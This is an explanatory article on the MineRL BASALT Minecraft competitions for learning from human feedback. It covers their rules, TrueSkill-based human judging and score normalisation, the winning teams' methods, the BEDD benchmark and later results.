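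BASALT's organisers allowed any method, even hand-written rewards and rules of behaviour, because they cared about whether agents could do the task at all and how much human feedback the agents needed. In the research track of Diamond, AIcrowd barred entrants from building in human knowledge of the game. Entrants couldn't, for example, add a reward for approaching trees or write a rule for switching between two policies. They could use only the supplied demonstrations and eight million interactions with the game, roughly 111 hours of play.

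This surprised some readers of the LessWrong post, and one found the contest less interesting because of it. The organiser replied that if rewards are hard to specify, it should be possible to find tasks where people are free to write one and still fail. The organiser was less sure about hand-written rules, which might work on the chosen tasks even though real tasks are too complex for them. The team was "sticking our necks out" by betting that such rules would fail, and had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve that way. The reader's worry was reasonable, because the success of hand-written rules on MakeWaterfall would be little evidence about tasks too complex for them.

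The main restriction banned entrants from using hidden data from the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the blocks around the agent, in either training or the final test. An entrant who wanted to reward the agent for being in a village had to work out from the image whether it was in one. The organisers reasoned that such data isn't available in the real world, so a method that relied on it would be useless outside the game. An organiser conceded on LessWrong that someone could get around the ban by using simulator data to find good training settings and then submitting code that contained only the settings, but thought this would hardly be worth the effort.

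The rules also limited training for all four tasks together to four days on a prescribed computer and ten hours of live human feedback. An early draft had allowed about five hours of feedback per task, twice as much in total. The computer was modest, and AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, the page for the following year's contest, lists six processor cores and a single K80 graphics card. The organisers set these limits so that they could afford to retrain the leading entries, and so that the prize wouldn't go to whoever could pay for the largest network and the most feedback.

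### From videos to a score

To judge the agents, the organisers first ran each one in Minecraft worlds it had never seen. A judge then read the task description, watched videos of two agents in the same world, and picked the one that had done the task better. Judges saw the game at normal resolution, but the software shrank each frame before passing it to the agent. The shrunken frames differed from those in the default training environment in ways too slight for people to see. Because a neural network might be sensitive to the difference, the organisers offered a slower training option with images identical to those the agents received during judging.

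The comparisons came in two rounds. In the first, entrants and visitors to the website judged the agents, with a $500 lottery as an incentive. The top 50 agents would then go on to a second round judged by paid contractors, in which entrants could not vote. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the organisers report that a reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons. They thank eight people for supplying the comparisons that decided the winners.

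TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft built for online games, turned these choices into scores. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that a player's performance varies from match to match around a fixed skill $s$, with standard deviation $b$. Leaving draws aside, the probability that player 1 beats player 2 is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,b}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player whose skill is higher by exactly $b$ wins 76 percent of the time.

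TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and an uncertainty, and updates both after every match. On the scale Microsoft used for its Xbox console, everyone starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. After one match between two newcomers, the winner has 29.2 and the loser 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. Later results move the estimates less, unless they are surprising. If two players have uncertainties of 2 and ratings ten points apart, each rating moves by 0.08 when the favourite wins and by 1.2 when the underdog wins. Matches with an unpredictable outcome are the most informative, and the BASALT organisers planned to pair agents so that they would learn as much as possible from each paid comparison.

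Each task had its own TrueSkill ratings, and the overall result was an average over the four. The proposal would first have rescaled every score $x$ to

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all entrants' scores on that task (not TrueSkill's own estimates for a single agent). This prevents a task with widely spread scores from dominating the average. But it goes wrong when all the agents perform almost alike, because $\sigma$ is then tiny and dividing by it inflates trivial differences.

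In a hypothetical contest with three agents and two tasks, all three fail the house task in much the same way but differ clearly on the cave task.

| | House score | Cave score | Average with $\sigma$ | Average with $\max(\sigma,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 25.1 | 23 | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| Agent B | 25.0 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent C | 24.9 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The standard deviation is 0.08 for houses and 1.63 for caves. Under the original formula, A gets $+1.22$ for its house and $-1.22$ for its cave, C gets the reverse, and all three agents tie. A's lead of 0.2 points on houses has cancelled a deficit of 4 points on caves. In the real contest the uncertainty of a single agent's score was typically around 0.7, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be luck. The organisers therefore changed the formula to

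$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

which leaves the cave scores as they were and shrinks the house scores to $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. Agent C now wins. The price is that a task on which everybody does about equally well, or equally badly, hardly counts towards the result.

Before awarding prizes, the organisers read the leading entrants' training code and reran it from scratch. The cap of four days and ten hours applied here as well, and entrants chose how to divide it among the four tasks. Code that needed live feedback had to come with an interface that a contractor could learn to use within half an hour. The retraining was meant to catch anyone who had trained an agent in a forbidden way and submitted it with code that appeared to follow the rules. It did not affect the scores. Shah and colleagues found no significant discrepancies and disqualified nobody.

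*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the contest into a permanent benchmark and kept the four tasks, the paired videos and TrueSkill.

### Problems the organisers expected

In the proposal, Shah and colleagues call human judging an "unavoidable evil", since almost any automatic measure would need the formal specification that these tasks lack. Different judges will not give exactly the same answers, so nobody can replicate the scores exactly. The organisers argued that repeating the evaluation should still give similar results, and that others could at least reproduce the videos by rerunning the training code. Individual judgements are also noisy, so the organisers planned to show judges examples of good and bad attempts beforehand and collect enough comparisons for the noise to average out.

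Entrants also can't learn from a ranking alone why an agent lost. The judges were to answer extra questions about specific features of each performance, but the organisers admitted that this would only partly solve the problem, because a judge may react to something that no question covers.

The organisers' reply on bias is the least satisfying. Judges may overlook things that matter or give weight to things that don't. The organisers said this was no major problem for a contest, where entrants should be trying to please the judges anyway, but that in real applications the judgements would have to reflect real value. This bias makes the judges' approval another proxy for what the designer wants. For example, a judge who skips through a video of the cloning baseline might see a good photograph of a waterfall and not notice that the agent didn't build the waterfall.

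## What BASALT found and what followed

About 300 people registered for the 2021 contest. The organisers received 271 submissions, but only ten teams entered an agent for every task. In the retrospective, which lists Wang as second author, Shah and colleagues give these scores for the top three teams and the behavioural cloning baseline, where zero is the average on each task.

| | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
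|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS owed its win entirely to waterfalls:

$$\frac{-0.23+2.81+0.15-0.06}{4}=0.67$$

It averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, compared with 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. It was about as bad as the baseline at finding caves.

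The floor of 1 in the scoring formula also affected the ranking. Under the proposal's original formula, which had no floor, the published scores put obsidian first with about 1.35, followed by NotYourRL with 0.89, a team called mina with 0.69, and KAIROS with 0.51. As intended, the floor reduced the weight of differences on houses, where the best and worst teams were only 0.30 points apart. But it also reduced the weight of differences on caves and pens, so KAIROS would come third without the floor even if the house task were left out.

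### The winning methods

The KAIROS team built a state machine, a program that switches between set modes of behaviour. To decide when to switch, it used a neural network that sorted each camera image into one of twelve classes, such as caves, mountains or water. The team trained this network on about 82,000 human-labelled images. Another component estimated the agent's position from its actions. At Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second and 20 frames per second, each frame of walking moves the agent about 22 centimetres.

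The team used imitation learning only for movement. They removed all other actions from the demonstrations and trained a policy to head for useful places, such as a good spot for a waterfall. Scripts handled all other actions, including throwing the snowball to end the episode once the classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, call the result "hybrid intelligence". The scripts avoid the baseline's trouble with waterfalls, because a script can pour the water no matter how rarely the demonstrators did. Judges also voted KAIROS the most human-like agent, despite the scripting.

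Team obsidian used only the demonstrations and the agent's own practice. Its algorithm, Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), learns $Q(x,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $x$. This gives both a policy, which favours actions with a high $Q$, and a reward function. If an action is worth 10 in total and the situation it leads to is worth 9, the action itself must bring a reward of 1, ignoring discounting. Unlike GAIL, IQ-Learn does not need to train a policy against a classifier. Shah and colleagues credit it with improving on GAIL by orders of magnitude. However, Divyansh Garg, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote the retrospective, and AIcrowd lists him as a member of the team.

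The team gave its agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. With this memory, the agent learned to swim, which requires repeating the same action many times. It also learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off. The team changed little between tasks except the available items, the network's size and the training time, so obsidian's second place is the best evidence from 2021 for a general method.

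### NotYourRL's unused reward model

NotYourRL planned to combine demonstrations with preference comparison. Its agent would first learn $Q$-values by imitating people. Then the team would collect preferences between clips, train a reward model on them, train the agent on that reward, record new clips, and repeat.

The team ran short of time to ask people for their preferences, so a program chose the better clip by three rules:

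- A clip of a human player beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The reward model learned to pick the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks. But training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team left the reward model out and submitted the agent they had trained by imitation.

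The 80 percent figure measures agreement with the three rules, which a network could follow without learning much about the task. For example, it might recognise how people move the camera without learning the purpose of a fence. The team similarly explained that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but may have carried too little information about the task. They thought real human judgements would probably have helped, but never tested this. The organisers gave NotYourRL the prize for the most creative research.

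### A feedback contest with little feedback

None of the top three teams used live human feedback, in which people compare or correct an agent's behaviour, though the rules allowed up to ten hours of it. The contest therefore provided almost no evidence about whether such feedback helps. All three teams did learn from human feedback in the organisers' broad sense, which includes demonstrations.

The incentives probably contributed. A team that wanted live feedback had to build an interface for it, find people to use it during development, and then judge, without a reward function, whether the agent had improved. With only a few months to work, labelling images or writing a rule was safer. Only about five teams used their own method, and the others modified or extended the supplied cloning code.

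The organisers had also expected hand-written rules to fail. They were wrong about the waterfall task, where KAIROS got the highest score of any team on any task. On the cave and pen tasks, the teams obsidian and NotYourRL did better with learned behaviour.

Shah and colleagues think another round of judging could plausibly have put the top three in a different order. Only 0.12 separates first from third, while TrueSkill's uncertainty is about 0.7 per task, or about 0.35 for an average over four tasks if the errors are independent. Shah and colleagues are more confident about the "large difference" between the top three and everybody else, but the gap between third and fourth is 0.50, only about as large as the uncertainty in the difference between two such averages. The judges often couldn't tell which agent was better. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the retrospective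 on the following year's contest, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) put the share of draws in 2021 at 80 percent.

The scores are also meaningful only within the group of agents being compared. An agent that scores 0.6 against weak opponents might score below zero against strong ones, so scores from different years are not comparable.

The public leaderboard gave entrants little reliable information during the contest because it was based on too few judgements. Its ranking was completely different from the final one. Progress on the tasks was also hard to see. Even on FindCave, which the organisers had meant to be the easy task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

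BASALT had fewer participants than its sister contest, MineRL Diamond, which had about 450 registrations and 1,190 submissions. Shah and colleagues suspect that the awkward submission system, poor leaderboard, difficult tasks and lack of a reward to check progress against all put people off. They recommended better tutorials and more baselines. They also recommended at least three months for judging, because they had announced the 2021 winners only about a week before the conference workshop.

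### The 2022 contest

For the second edition, the organisers supplied VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft using videos of people playing. Entrants could fine-tune it for the four tasks. The new version of the simulator also made agents use the keyboard and mouse much as people do, even to craft items in a menu.

Wang helped propose this contest, but there is no sign that Wang helped run it. *BEDD*, by Milani and colleagues, cites a 2022 proposal led by Anssi Kanervisto, with Wang as the fifth of eight authors. The 2022 retrospective's long author list includes entrants as well as organisers, but not Wang.

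AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced $20,000 in ordinary prizes and another $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three tasks. An agent would reach that level on a task if judges preferred it to human demonstrations at least half the time. According to AIcrowd, the organisers replaced the misleading public leaderboard with their own grades. They watched one recording per task and graded it from 1 to 5, with 2 for the baseline and 5 for human level. These grades didn't count towards the final result.

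The number of teams rose from 37 to 63, and the number of submissions from 271 to 504. In the 2022 retrospective, Milani and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to less experienced teams, because the number of teams beating the baselines hardly changed. They report 10 such teams in 2021 and 11 in 2022, but these seem to be the numbers of teams on the final leaderboards. By average score, seven teams beat the baseline in 2021 and eight in 2022.

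The organisers also had judges rate two expert human players and an agent that acted at random:

| | Better human | Other human | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
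| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp won with an approach much like the one KAIROS used the year before. A fine-tuned VPT model moved the agent around, while image classifiers and detectors trained on labelled frames detected caves, animals and flat ground. Once these found a target, scripts took over. To build a house, the agent ran hard-coded sequences for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam used VPT to search the demonstrations for the moment most like the present one, then copied what the human player did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations had become too different. Voggite improved on plain cloning by giving rare actions more weight in training, which addresses the problem of the single action that pours the water.

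KAIROS returned with a different method that combined IQ-Learn with people's comparisons of videos recorded during training. The organisers had hoped to see this kind of method, but it came ninth of 11, just below the baseline. The last-placed team, KABasalt, connected VPT to the *imitation* library to try to learn a reward from preferences. The team spent much of its effort making incompatible software work together, so its score is weak evidence about the library's algorithms. Both teams won research prizes from the contest's advisers, who generally preferred ambitious ideas even when the scores were low. Milani and colleagues treat KAIROS as an example of the tension between a contest's purpose and what it measures.

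Judges from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service, called between 28 and 44 percent of the comparisons draws, depending on the task, down from 80 percent. The drop may mean that the agents had become easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with 65 online workers and required them to justify each choice.

### From contest to benchmark

BEDD made the contest's data available for later research. It contains 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, in 13,928 videos, with the keys and mouse movements for every frame. It also has 3,049 comparisons, made by people, among 17 players: 13 teams from 2022, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. Researchers can rate a new agent against these players without repeating all the old comparisons. Its example code uses the *imitation* library to train a behavioural cloning agent on top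 of VPT.

Besides picking a winner, the judges answered detailed questions, and their answers give a better idea of what GoUp could do. It made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures. Recording only whether the agent made a waterfall would not have shown these differences.

The comparisons that produced this detail took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each. Some newer Minecraft benchmarks use automatic checks instead. In *EviCraft* (2026), agents earn points for 22 survival milestones, which software checks against the state of the game. The 723 building tasks for language models in *MineCEraft* (2026) also come with executable checks, and the civil engineer who designed them concentrated on instructions that a program can verify objectively. Automatic checks make scoring repeatable and require little human work, but they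 rule out requests like "make a beautiful waterfall".

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on BASALT's own tasks. Its system, Mirror, uses one network to generate what should happen next and another to predict which keys to press. The first is a video model, trained on about 2,900 hours of recorded play and then on the BASALT demonstrations, that generates the next moments of video as a skilled player might produce them. The second predicts which actions would make that happen, and the agent tries them. The second network then trains on the actions taken and what followed. Even a failed attempt gives it a correct example, because the action and its result are both recorded.

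The first column shows how often Mirror succeeded after five hours of practice in the game, with no reward and no record of human key presses. The second shows how often it succeeded when Ryu and colleagues trained the action network on human key presses instead. The third shows the best result on each task from four vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into actions.

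| | Mirror | Mirror, human actions | Best of four | UniTeam | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 45% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Almost every agent failed to find caves in 2021, but performance on that task is now close to human level. A learned agent can complete the waterfall task, but no learned agent in the comparison completed the pen or the house, and GoUp's scripts from 2022 are still far ahead on houses. The percentages are rough because each task had only 11 test worlds, so one more success adds nine points. The two versions of Mirror differ by one world on caves and one on waterfalls.

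Ryu and colleagues used fixed criteria instead of BASALT's human judges. A waterfall counts if the agent places the water and has the waterfall in view at the end, and for Mirror, running out of time also counts as taking the picture. Nobody judged whether the waterfall was beautiful. GoUp's houses show how much the scoring method can change the result. By the fixed criteria, GoUp succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for people, but the judges in 2022 gave its houses 1.11 and the two humans' houses 2.28 and 2.34.
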